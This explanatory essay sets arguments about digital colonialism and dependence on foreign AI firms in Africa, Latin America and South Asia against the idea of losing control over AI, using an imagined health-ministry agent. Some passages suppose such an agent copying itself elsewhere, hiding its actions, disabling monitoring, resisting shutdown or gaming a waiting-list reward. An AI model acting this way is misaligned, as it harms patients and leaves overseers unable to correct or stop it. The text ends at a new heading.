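# Digital colonialism arguments and the question of losing control over AI

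## What digital colonialism and loss of control mean

Digital colonialism is the view that control of digital technology by foreign firms and states reproduces colonial domination. Activists and scholars in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, and many in Europe and North America, have applied it to telecoms, social media and personal data, and now apply it to artificial intelligence. Loss of control is the worry, mostly from computer science, that people might become unable to reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, whoever owns it. The two ideas have separate histories, but a government's purchase of one AI system can raise both.

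Suppose the health ministry of a lower-income country rents an AI agent from a foreign firm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), in its preliminary report, defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act on its own towards goals, using whatever tools it has. The ministry's agent orders medicines and moves stock between districts, using passwords to the ministry's purchasing system and clinic records. If it starts cancelling orders for a drug the clinics need, who can switch it off?

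That depends first on where the model runs. If it is proprietary and runs on the firm's servers, the ministry can withdraw the passwords it gave out, but it cannot inspect or change the model. The firm can also end the service whenever it likes, including during a trade dispute, even if the agent is working perfectly. The panel, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, rates outsiders' control over proprietary models as "none". The ministry could instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and keep the agent on its own machines. The panel rates outsiders' control over open-weight models as medium and notes that the producer cannot revoke access. The producer also cannot monitor how people use the model or intervene against misuse, so the ministry would lose the firm's help when something goes wrong.

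All of this assumes that someone can switch the agent off. A sufficiently capable agent might have copied itself to a server elsewhere, or hidden what it was doing until the stock ran out. The licence and the firm's nationality would then matter little, because the firm could not stop the agent either.

### The colonial vocabulary

Definitions of digital colonialism vary in breadth. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2026) collected several in *Colonialismo digital*, a review of 51 academic texts. In 2019, Michael Kwet, who has written on technology firms in South Africa, defined digital colonialism as a structural form of domination through centralised ownership and control of software, hardware and network connectivity. Toussaint Nothias, a communication researcher at New York University, defines it much more broadly, as a social system in which a handful of actors extract profit,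 data, labour and natural resources around the world, keep others dependent on their products, and impose their own norms in the name of progress and benevolent aid.

The reviewers also found three uses of the term that do not fit together well. Some authors use it as a comparison, in which technology companies take users' data as colonists took land, and anyone with a phone counts as colonised, whether in Paris or Nairobi. Others mean a new stage of colonialism, in which American and Chinese corporations dominate states, including former imperial powers such as Spain. A third group means that the old domination continues over the same countries with new tools. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo would reserve the term for this third use. If the ministry governs a former colony, its contract clearly fits that use, but an identical contract with a Spanish ministry would fit only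 the two looser ones.

Data colonialism is a narrower thesis. Nick Couldry, of the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, of the State University of New York at Oswego, argue that companies appropriate human life as data much as colonisers once appropriated land and resources. In *The Decolonial Turn in Data and Technology Research* (2022), they call colonial extraction "a real, not metaphorical, feature of capitalist accumulation". They see the same empty consent in clicking "accept" as in the *Requerimiento*, the edict that Spanish conquerors read out in a language their listeners did not understand, before dispossessing them.

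The historian Quinn Slobodian, in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, thinks the analogy is weak here because people under colonial rule could hardly miss it, whereas most users never see their data being harvested. He adds that empires mostly ruled through local intermediaries, whom the literature on data colonialism tends to underplay. His first objection applies less to the ministry, which knows whom it depends on. The second applies fairly closely, since the officials who signed the contract would be the intermediaries.

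Coloniality refers to the hierarchies of power, knowledge and race that outlast formal colonial rule. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo take the term from the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres, who wrote in 2007 of lasting patterns of power that still shape culture, work and the production of knowledge. The concept covers more than ownership. Even if a ministry bought its AI agent from a local company, the system could still treat foreign medical practice as the norm and local practice as a deviation.

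The usual name for the remedy is digital sovereignty, the capacity of a state, people or community to decide how its data, infrastructure and AI are used. The definition includes peoples and communities because an Indigenous nation may claim this capacity against its own government as well as against a foreign firm. The Guatemalan lawyer Renata Ávila described the ministry's first problem in *Digital Sovereignty or Digital Colonialism* (2018), several years before AI agents were available to buy. She warned that automating public services brought with it "the ability to fully control and disrupt those services, even remotely".

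Ávila's article is part of a history in which activists took up digital colonialism before most academics did. *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (Nothias, 2025) shows that digital rights activists from the Global South spent the preceding decade developing and popularising the idea. Nothias argues that their work, together with older critiques of technological power, helps explain why scholars in law, anthropology, computer science and other fields arrived at similar frameworks at about the same time. In an interview for NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, he goes a little further and says that the activists in many ways inspired the scholarship. He has studied Free Basics, a Facebook programme that let people in poorer countries open selected sites without paying for data. Because of technical faults, some users paid nearly $100 million in total in a single year, according to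 internal company documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reviewed.

The academic literature differs from the movement behind it. Of the 51 texts in García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo's review, 36 have a lead author at an institution in the North, and 45 are in English (the reviewers searched only in English and Spanish). Influence also runs in both directions. Digital Rights Monitor, a Pakistani outlet, explains digital colonialism to its readers partly through Kwet, whom it introduces as a visiting fellow at Yale Law School. Kwet likens digital infrastructure to colonial railways and sea routes. Arguments about the South therefore don't always come from the South, and an author's institution may not be in the region the author comes from.

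"Global South" is a disputed label. It usually means countries in Africa, Latin America, Asia and elsewhere that share a position of disadvantage, often a colonial one. The American activist Carl Oglesby used it in 1969 when he criticised the Vietnam War, and it spread in the 1980s after the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line between rich and poor countries by income per head. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 people who work on AI ethics and global politics, and drew four complaints from the interviews: the label lumps together countries with very different degrees of power and technical development, makes them sound backward in innovation and regulation, implies that their people do not understand technology, and suggests that AI spreads only outwards from the centre. Some writers prefer "Majority World", but many interviewees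 said they felt pressure to keep using "Global South" because research and funding structures reward it. The sample is small and entirely English-speaking, but the researchers' advice to name particular regions and communities is sensible whether or not one accepts the label.

### Loss of control

The ministry's agent would probably run on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Few countries make such systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world, so a ministry in almost any country would be buying from abroad.

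The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Control has not been lost in this sense if a foreign firm can still steer the AI agent a ministry uses, even if the ministry itself has little or no say.

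Loss of control would require three conditions at once. The system must be able to do things such as evade monitors, carry out long plans and resist shutdown. It must also tend to use these capabilities harmfully. Finally, its deployment must give it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach and what it has permission to do. Of the three, the ministry has the most say over deployment, since it chose which passwords to hand over.

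A harmful propensity could come from a person who instructs the system to escape control. The more common concern is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Developers can cause it by rewarding something that only roughly matches what they want. An agent rewarded for shorter waiting lists might learn to remove patients from them. A model can also learn the wrong goal from good examples. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

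Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the intentions that count are those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. An agent that does exactly what its foreign developer wants could still be misaligned with the clinics' intentions.

Other definitions are broader. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI about a breach of one company's systems by another company's agents, counts any situation in which people can no longer depend on being able to steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This definition has no condition about the cost of recovery. If the ministry's agent ran loose for a week before engineers shut it down cheaply, that week would count as a loss of control under the panel's definition but not under Bengio and colleagues'.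 People who disagree about whether loss of control has already happened may partly be disagreeing about how to define it. Loss of control also doesn't have to be an accident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people could cause it by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

Loss of control can also be sudden or gradual. In a sudden loss, the agent disables its monitoring over a weekend and on Monday nobody can get back in. In a gradual one, the ministry lets its purchasing staff go, officials get used to approving whatever the agent proposes, and after some years no one remembers how to order medicines without it. Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction between active loss of control, where systems undermine oversight, and passive loss, where people rely on AI so heavily that their control wears away. The two distinctions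 overlap but are not the same, since a system could undermine oversight slowly. There is some evidence of the loss of skill that could contribute to passive loss of control. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis, though this measures a skill and is far from showing that anyone lost control.

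Digital colonialism and loss of control over AI are most alike when control is lost gradually. A ministry that can no longer work without its AI agent closely resembles the ministries described in the literature on digital colonialism. The difference is whether the government still has someone to sue, tax or bargain with.

Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Some experts think loss of control could lead to such an outcome. Others find this implausible because they expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Loss of control is not always an existential risk. The cancelled drug orders, for example, could kill people without threatening humanity as a whole.

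### One phrase for two losses

Even careful documents use the same everyday words for these meanings. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may be able to use AI while "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". Three pages later, the Panel warns that "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly" as people give systems more agency. The first warning describes control passing from a country to the foreign firms it relies on, while the second describes people losing control without anyone else gaining it, except arguably the AI system itself.

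Some critics dislike the second way of talking altogether. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) singles out as sensible a line in the panel's report that traces harm to design and deployment decisions. Salvaggio has a point about blame, since people would have built the ministry's agent, sold it and connected it to the drug supply. But the ministry could know whom to blame and still not know how to stop the agent.

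### Bletchley and the three stances

The two discussions overlapped at an official level in November 2023, when the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's declaration emphasised safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, cybersecurity and problems of control. It also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, which are much closer to the concerns of digital colonialism's critics. The governments present commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among those that nominated advisers for its 2026 edition. The advisers gave only technical feedback, so a nomination does not show that a government agrees with the report.

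The contact did not produce a common agenda. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to risks at the frontier and dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition had covered. They left the broader concerns to other assessments, including one by the UN panel that Bengio also co-chairs, with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. In a foreword to the same edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw instead tied AI safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and asked for fair access to computing power and data.

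Writers on digital colonialism fall into three groups on the question of losing control over AI. Some argue that talk of AI catastrophe takes attention or resources away from harms that people already suffer. Others analyse dependence on foreign technology without mentioning loss of control, so their view of it is unknown. A third group argues that sovereignty has to include human control over AI, because a people cannot decide how a system is used if nobody can direct it.

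## How scholars in Africa, Latin America and South Asia describe dependence on foreign AI firms

Writers on digital colonialism give broadly the same account of dependence, whatever they think about losing control over AI. Firms collect data from people in poorer countries. Low-paid workers, often in those same countries, label the data and filter out the worst of it. Foreign firms own the computers and models that turn the data into products, which they sell back to the people the data came from. The products reflect their makers' assumptions about what counts as a disease, a good borrower or a suspicious person. Writers disagree about which step does the most damage, and therefore about who should have the power to stop it.

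### A health service from data to diagnosis

Cooke, a strategy consultant in California, writes in *In the Data Age, Digital Sovereignty is a Decolonization Project* that Kenya's health ministry has partnered with Microsoft to create an AI for its health services, but gives no details. None of the scholars discussed here follows a Kenyan health product through every step, so the example below is an imaginary service that a foreign firm supplies and nurses use to decide which patients to refer to a hospital. Real cases from elsewhere show how each step works.

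A foreign AI firm may take personal data such as patient records out of Kenya only if the destination has adequate safeguards or the person consents, according to *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development* (Salami, 2024). Consent offers little protection to a patient who has walked two hours to a clinic and must tick a box before seeing the nurse. *Making data colonialism liveable* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019) argues that laws relying on consent are also weak because firms combine separate collections of data, so a person who agrees to one use cannot know what the combination will reveal. *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) explains that lending apps in Africa already judge borrowers by their browsing history and location. If a lender could also buy conclusions drawn from clinic records, a patient might be refused a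 loan over an illness she had mentioned only to the nurse. The legal scholar Julie Cohen has proposed limits on combining data, but Couldry and Mejias doubt that these limits will become law, because firms collect data in order to combine it.

People then have to prepare the data. Some mark tumours on scans so that a model can learn to find them, and others read violent or sexual text so that a chatbot can learn to avoid it. Salami reports that Sama, a Californian company that did outsourced work for Facebook, had around 200 moderators in Kenya and paid some of them as little as $1.50 an hour, though the arrangement came under review after investigations and court action. Moderators in Nairobi who worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT also complained of low pay, abrupt dismissals and trauma from gruesome material. Kwet notes in *Digital colonialism* that a moderator in India could earn as little as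 $3,500 a year, even after a rise from $1,400. None of these workers labelled medical records, and medical work may pay differently.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, are more ambivalent about this kind of work than most writers on the subject. They grant that it can bring economic development and flexible hours, even though firms pay very little for it and take little interest in working conditions. They see colonialism's role as indirect, in that colonial history still affects labour laws and how strictly states enforce them, and a firm that can move work across borders can profit from the differences between countries.

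Africa has about 1% of the world's data centre capacity and uses most of it to run models rather than train them, according to *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, a 2026 op-ed from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA). The United States has around three-quarters of the high-performance computing used to train advanced AI. The Kenyan service would therefore probably run its model on an American firm's cloud. Kwet explains that this matters even when the software is free, because an open-source licence lets users study and change a program, but they cannot exercise those rights when it runs on the cloud provider's machine.

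Renting from a foreign firm also subjects the clinic's records to foreign law. Soy points out in *Data was never free* that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel technology companies to produce data stored anywhere in the world. They could demand the records even from a server in Nairobi if an American company ran it. Kenyan law would still govern what the clinic and the firm do in Kenya, so Cooke goes too far in concluding that laws like the CLOUD Act make local data protection effectively meaningless.

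The firm now sells the service to the ministry. Kwet compares this to the colonial trade in raw materials, in which the colony exported cotton or ore and bought back manufactured goods. He adds that the problem gets worse over time, because the firm with the best data builds the best service, which attracts more users, who supply more data. A Kenyan start-up without the clinics' records could hardly catch up. Soy, who works at the ACTS AI Institute in Nairobi, gives the starkest example, in which a Ghanaian patient's data help to shape a drug that is then sold to Ghana at a price Ghana cannot afford. Soy does not name the drug, so the example illustrates how this could happen but is not evidence that it has.

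The evidence is firmer for software in general. Birhane cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, while local developers write add-ons and extensions for foreign packages. That figure alone is weak evidence of colonialism, because many rich countries also import most of their software. To argue that these imports amount to colonialism, these writers also have to claim that the buyers supplied the raw material and can't realistically stop using the foreign software.

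Finally, the service reflects its makers' idea of good medicine. Birhane gives the example of breast cancer. Mammograms save lives in rich countries, but a 2019 study by Eleanor Black and Robyn Richmond found that they are not an effective way to reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients tend to be younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Self-examination and examination by a clinician work better there. A model trained on American hospital data to use mammograms for early detection would recommend the wrong test to Kenyan women.

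Mkalama and Ragnet (2025), in *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya’s Silicon Savannah*, write that when an algorithm tells Kenyan farmers to plant on Tuesday, they no longer consult community elders or local signs of the weather. They add that 87% of smallholders historically used changes in trees to forecast the weather, though this figure doesn't measure how many have given up the practice.

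### Infrastructure, appropriation and coloniality

Kwet argues that foreign firms' power comes from controlling infrastructure. An earlier article with the same title (Kwet, 2019) used South Africa as a case study to argue that this control leads to other forms of domination. Kwet has a doctorate from Rhodes University in South Africa and has worked at the University of Johannesburg and Yale, according to Bot Populi's *Michael Kwet*.

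Kwet's best example is South African schools. By 2021 Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the country's nine provincial education departments, and it trained teachers to use its products. It also proposed that the national department collect data "for the lifecycle of the user", from school into adulthood, so that the government could study how education relates to employment. Kwet thinks that children who learn on Microsoft's software, including those who become programmers, will prefer it as adults without being forced to use it.

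As a remedy, Kwet proposes decentralising technology by "placing control directly into the hands of the people", largely through free software. He is wary of simply handing the infrastructure to the state. The South African education department has been expanding its own cloud, and he worries that officials could use it to watch pupils and teachers.

Couldry and Mejias think the decisive step comes much earlier, when a firm first turns life into data. They reject the slogan that "data is the new oil" because data, unlike oil, exist only after someone has arranged daily life so that it leaves records. In the clinic, a nurse who used to talk to patients would now enter their answers to fixed questions because the service needs them in that form. Couldry and Mejias call such arrangements "data relations" and expect them to become as ordinary as the relation between worker and employer. They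 call the firms involved the "social quantification sector", which includes device makers, platforms, data brokers and any business that has come to depend on tracking its customers. On this view, a patient gains little by deleting an app, because the whole society has reorganised around collecting data.

Couldry and Mejias say that Kwet's theory could be redescribed as surveillance capitalism in a neo-colonial setting, and that it barely covers China or knowledge. Their criticism has some merit, because a theory about American infrastructure would not account for a Kenyan company that gathered clinic records as greedily as Microsoft. But Kwet's account covers a case that theirs handles badly, in which a ministry keeps every patient record in the country and under its own control, yet could not run its clinics if an American firm raised its prices.

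Mohamed and colleagues were much closer to the industry when they published *Decolonial AI*. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind in London and Png was at the University of Oxford, though they state that the views are their own. The paper divides the effects of coloniality in AI into oppression, exploitation and dispossession. Algorithmic oppression occurs when an automated system entrenches a group's low position, as when predictive policing learns from discriminatory arrests. Exploitation covers badly paid data work and the testing of unfinished systems on people with weak legal protection. Dispossession occurs when policies concentrate power, assets or rights among a minority.

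Their example of exploitative testing is the British political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. They write that it tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in American and British elections, partly because Nigeria and Kenya had weaker data protection than Britain. Salami repeats the example. The order of events fits Nigeria better than Kenya, because the company had already worked on the 2016 American campaign before Kenya's election. Weak data protection could still explain why the company chose Kenya.

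As an example of dispossession, these scholars point to how international rules are written. A 2019 review of AI ethics guidelines found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented in the debate. At the G20 summit that year, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows, the Osaka Track, because they did not think it reflected their interests. A smaller country that depends on one supplier may not feel able to refuse.

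Most of the remedies in *Decolonial AI* are for people who build AI. The paper recommends that developers examine their assumptions as they work, not only in an ethics review afterwards. It also recommends that they learn from people at the edges of the industry, which Mohamed and colleagues call reverse tutelage, after the way colonised peoples changed opinion in the imperial capitals. Their example is a system for scoring toxic language, which its makers improved after affected users exposed its faults. The third remedy is political and would give communities ways to contest and reverse what a system does to them.

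The first two could make the Kenyan service much better. If its engineers spent a year listening to nurses in Kisumu, they would probably learn not to recommend mammograms. But the ministry would still be renting the service from the firm that owns it.

### African arguments for communities and for states

Abeba Birhane, who was born in Ethiopia, wrote about the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa while she was a doctoral candidate at University College Dublin. She argues that corporations drive it by offering solutions, whereas governments drove traditional colonialism by force. In 2016 Facebook announced that it was using satellite images and computer vision to map the population of most of Africa. Birhane objects to the data gathering and to the company appointing itself the authority on where Africans live while presenting this as humanitarian aid.

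She does not reject AI, or even all Western AI. One of her favourable examples is a model that a Kenyan researcher and her team developed to detect early disease in cassava plants. She also does not assume that local or public ownership will protect people. The Kenyan state owns 35% of Safaricom, the country's big mobile phone company, but Vodafone controls 40%, and in 2019 Safaricom paid out $620 million in profits as dividends while poor borrowers carried the debts of digital lending. The Kenyan government's own national biometric identity scheme threatened to shut out minorities who have long struggled to get the birth certificates and identity cards needed to enrol.

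Birhane wants communities, especially their most vulnerable members, to have a central role in designing and regulating the systems used on them. She argues that African governments should ask who benefits from a system before importing it, and she wants enforceable safeguards for individual rights. She says less about what should happen when a community and a ministry disagree, which a right to be consulted usually does not settle.

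Salami, of Veeta Advisory Hub in Lagos, relies much more on governments. By her count, 36 of Africa's 54 countries had data protection laws, and only 26 of those had an authority to enforce them. She wants stronger laws, sensitive data kept within national borders, open-source software, local data centres and trade agreements that protect African interests. She would still work with multinational companies if they agreed to transfer skills and knowledge. But she concedes that keeping data in the country can extend a government's power of surveillance, and that local ownership does not guarantee ethical conduct.

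Some governments have invoked digital sovereignty to shut down the internet or spy on opponents. Soy therefore judges whether sovereignty is genuine by asking whether citizens benefit from state control of data and have rights within it. For example, Kenya's High Court halted an iris-scanning campaign by Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, and ordered the deletion of biometric data gathered without an adequate legal basis. In this case the state, through its judges, protected individuals against a foreign company. The same rights would also need to protect individuals whose complaint was against the Kenyan government.

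Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, argues in *The New Empire of AI* (2025) that AI is deepening inequality between countries along lines that colonial empires laid down. The Ideas Letter lists the book among several recent ones with "empire" or "empires" in the title, as a sign of how ordinary this vocabulary has become. Birhane had to explain in 2020 why anyone should compare a technology company to a colonial power, but by 2026 the comparison was familiar enough that writers had to specify which version they meant.

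### Latin American arguments about knowledge

Latin American writers can draw on the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who argued that colonial power survives in four areas of life, namely authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Paola Ricaurte, of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, applies this theory to data. According to Couldry and Mejias, she traces "epistemic violence" (harm done by treating a people's knowledge as worthless) against women, Indigenous peoples and ethnic groups from early colonialism to current data practices. Mohamed and colleagues quote her as saying that a data-centred view of the world "denies the existence of alternative worlds and epistemologies".

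Suppose the imagined health service ran in southern Mexico. Its records would have fields for diagnosis and prescription, but probably none for what a Maya midwife had noticed about the mother. After a few years the ministry would have excellent statistics that left out what midwives knew, and someone would conclude from them that midwives contributed little. Ricaurte argues that a national government can cause the same harm as easily as a foreign firm can, so moving the servers to Mexico City would not help.

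Mohamed and colleagues write that Ricaurte's remedies include technological sovereignty and agency, changes to data governance, attention to ecological damage, and imagining other digital futures. These remedies give sovereignty to peoples and communities more than to government ministries. Ricaurte also founded the network Tierra Común with Couldry and Mejias to connect activists, scholars and citizens, many of them Latin American, who work on decolonising data. Two of the network's three founders work in London and New York State, so it is hard to sort the theories neatly by region.

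Another group in the region asked for stronger states. In March 2023, AI researchers at Khipu, a Latin American machine learning conference held in Uruguay, issued the Montevideo declaration, which called for, among other things, greater sovereignty for Latin American countries over strategic and regulatory questions in AI. Many of the signatories build AI systems themselves, so it isn't surprising that they saw the lack of regional capacity as the problem. Ricaurte is more inclined to ask what that capacity would be used for.

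Giselle Ferreira and her co-authors, Brazilian researchers whom Kwet quotes, found a "striking" resemblance between Brazilian schools and the South African ones he describes. In both countries, technology companies gave their products to disadvantaged students, collected data and treated it in a way that made local differences irrelevant.

Latin America also supplies some of the raw materials. Chile, Argentina and Bolivia have large reserves of lithium, which is used in batteries. By Kwet's figures, Bolivia raised its miners' minimum wage to $250 a month in 2016, while Australian miners earned an average of around $9,000 a month. The gap is far too large to be explained by comparing a minimum with an average. Mining also takes the least theory to connect to colonialism, because Spain was extracting silver from Bolivia in the sixteenth century.

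### South Asian arguments about value and caste

Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami work at IT for Change, a research and advocacy organisation in Bengaluru. They are mainly concerned with who captures the economic value of the intelligence that firms derive from data. In *Governing the Resource of Data* (2022) they propose a "semi-commons", in which shared and private claims on the same resource coexist. A community would have a claim on the data it generates, and a firm could use that data only on terms that respected the claim.

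In the Kenyan clinics, this might mean that the firm could train its model on patient records only if the district got access to the model or a share of the income. Ricaurte would instead ask whether the form had left out the midwife, a problem that sharing the income would not fix. The two remedies could even conflict, since a community that earns money from its data has a reason to produce more of it.

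More recent Indian writing is angrier, and much of the anger is about land and water. After India hosted the AI Impact Summit in 2026, the first of the global AI summits to be held in the Global South, the legal scholars Vijay K. Tiwari of Kolkata and Kaif Siddiqui of Hyderabad wrote in The Wire that investment pledges had crowded out everything else. The government had offered data centres a 20-year tax holiday. In their reading of the research, data centres create few permanent jobs and the tax breaks rarely pay for themselves. They also ask whether India is helping to build the infrastructure that will wipe out its own software industry.

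They compare the result to a notorious 1991 memorandum in which Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage countries impeccable. As communities in the North resist data centres, companies move the facilities to places where people find it harder to object. Within India, they fear that those places will be home to tribal communities and to Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. They do not name a data centre that has displaced such a community, so this fear needs testing against where companies actually build. But the argument exposes a weakness in any theory that considers only foreign firms and the nation. In their account, the Indian government invites the companies in, and the communities at risk can't count on it to speak for them.

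Tiwari and Siddiqui call for resistance and solidarity among marginalised people but do not specify an institution, which leaves open who decides. For example, a Kenyan ministry might want to share clinic records with a foreign AI firm when a pastoralist community in the north refuses and one of its members, who has cancer, is happy to consent. Under the data protection laws that Salami favours, the member's consent could be enough. Birhane and Ricaurte would give the community much more say, and Gurumurthy and Chami might allow the records to be shared on certain conditions. All of these scholars could call their preferred outcome digital sovereignty.

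### Whether "colonialism" is a metaphor

Jim Thatcher and colleagues proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2016 as a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias use it literally, and say so in nearly everything they write on the subject. They are referring only to the long-term function of historic colonialism, which was to take resources on a vast scale, make the taking seem normal and so supply capitalism with new fuel. They admit that the methods differ.

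In *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* (2020), Stefano Calzati, who has since worked at Delft University of Technology, objects that the theory of data colonialism starts by assuming that colonialism, the data industry and the self each have a fixed essence, and so overlooks their material histories. He makes this objection especially about China. He prefers to describe the turning of life into data as the product of a complex network that runs on an abstract digital way of reasoning, and he wants researchers to study it through ethnography.

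Couldry and Mejias reply that critics have confused two uses of theory. One can say that the data industry has universal ambitions, which it plainly does, without saying that they play out the same way everywhere. They find it curious that anyone would call the first claim a colonising move. Their reply is good on local variation but weaker on China. They treat China and the West as the two poles of data colonialism, but a company in Shenzhen that collects data from people in Shenzhen is not continuing Spanish or British rule over anyone. To include that company, "colonialism" has to mean any taking of data, no matter who takes it or from whom, and the word is then less useful for explaining why Kenya is in a worse position than Denmark.

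María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord, who write about Latin America, make a second criticism, pointing out that data companies do not use brutal physical violence. They prefer the term "data extractivism", which borrows from Latin American arguments over mining and plantations. Couldry and Mejias answer that colonial powers also came to rule through law and supposedly scientific record-keeping, so the absence of violence does not rule out colonialism. This is true, but colonial courts, unlike Microsoft, could call on soldiers if people ignored them.

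Another difference is that data can be copied, so a clinic that shares its records still has them, while a village that loses its land can no longer farm it. The patients may lose privacy, bargaining power or a loan, but those losses come from what the firm does with its copy. The colonial comparison therefore seems strongest for the parts of the AI industry that use up land, minerals, water and people's working lives, and weaker for data collection, which Couldry and Mejias put at the centre. They could answer that the comparison is about consequences over centuries, but in their 2019 article they say only that those consequences "may be as far-reaching" as those of historic colonialism, so part of their claim is a forecast.

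The colonial comparison can also hide what people in former colonies do for themselves. Couldry and Mejias report that the sociologist Antonio Casilli warns against treating countries with a colonial past as mere victims that neither change nor have agency. Events in Kenya support his point. Moderators there have gone to court, and judges have ordered a foreign company to delete its data. The country has also made its own decision on a project so large that a colonial administration would have taken orders from London. In May 2026 it suspended a billion-dollar data centre because the centre would have used a third of the national generating capacity, according to SAIIA.

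Couldry and Mejias argue that if data companies are colonising human life, reforming particular companies will not be enough, and the society that depends on them has to change profoundly. Someone who treats colonialism as a metaphor here could be content with competition law, better wages and stricter contracts. A ministry negotiating with a supplier next month would probably ask for much the same terms either way.

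### How dependence stands in 2026

In 2021 Kwet dismissed the idea that China rivalled the United States, citing figures that showed American firms taking 76% of global profits in software and IT services and Chinese firms 10%. The picture for AI models now looks different. SAIIA's op-ed reports that Chinese open-weight models account for a larger share of global downloads than American ones. Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama, and Malaysia has built its national AI programme on a DeepSeek model, which nobody in Washington can switch off now that Malaysia has downloaded it.

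This frees a government from American control over only one layer, the model. Running it still requires chips, usually from a foreign company, and Chinese firms have begun to withhold their best systems. The United States and China together host roughly 86% of the world's data centre capacity. Foreign vendors supply 80 to 90% of Africa's cloud services, according to research that Moloto (2026) reports in *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* from a discussion with Geci Karuri-Sebina of the Wits School of Governance in Johannesburg.

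Several African countries are building data centres to reduce their dependence on the United States and Europe. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has offered to help them, and its representatives describe this as a way to achieve data sovereignty. Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, instead calls it the "leasing" of African sovereignty. Huawei began investing in Kenya in 1998, as Calzati (2022) notes in *‘Data sovereignty’ or ‘Data colonialism’?*. A government that moved its health records from an American cloud to a Huawei data centre in its own capital would gain physical possession of the records, but it might still depend on Huawei for repairs.

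African ownership tends to be partial in the same way. Cassava Technologies, an African company, runs an "AI factory" on hardware from the American chip designer Nvidia, which is also a Cassava shareholder. InkubaLM, a language model for isiZulu, isiXhosa and other African languages, is one of the few models that African teams both built and own. It shows that these teams can make models for languages that large firms neglect, but training a frontier model would take far more computing power than the continent has.

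SAIIA's op-ed defines sovereignty modestly, as the capacity to choose one's dependencies. It proposes that states pool resources through shared regional computing, small open-source models and joint bargaining for chips, perhaps with money from the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries set up. International agreements have been easier to reach, but they have not yet added any chip factories or power capacity. At the Indian summit, more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which made wider access to computing power an objective. In July 2026, 29 countries, among them Brazil and South Africa, founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai on China's initiative.

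In South Africa, this dependence has extended to the writing of AI policy. In April 2026 the communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy after at least six of its 67 academic references turned out to be fabricated. Officials had used generative AI to write the draft and had not checked the result. It would have created a national AI commission and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, and much of its substance was sound, according to one op-ed. Scholars of digital colonialism use these tools too. Salami acknowledges ChatGPT's help in structuring her article on Africa's dependence on foreign technology.

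## The case that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from colonial harm

Some critics of dependence on foreign AI firms also argue that warnings about AI catastrophe make that dependence harder to see and to end. Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale make this argument in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a short essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York. Both were writing about the South as doctoral candidates at European universities, Singh at Edinburgh and Vale at Leiden. Their latest sources date from 2021, before ChatGPT. Their main target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for imagining a superintelligent machine that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips.

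### Harm that is existential for someone

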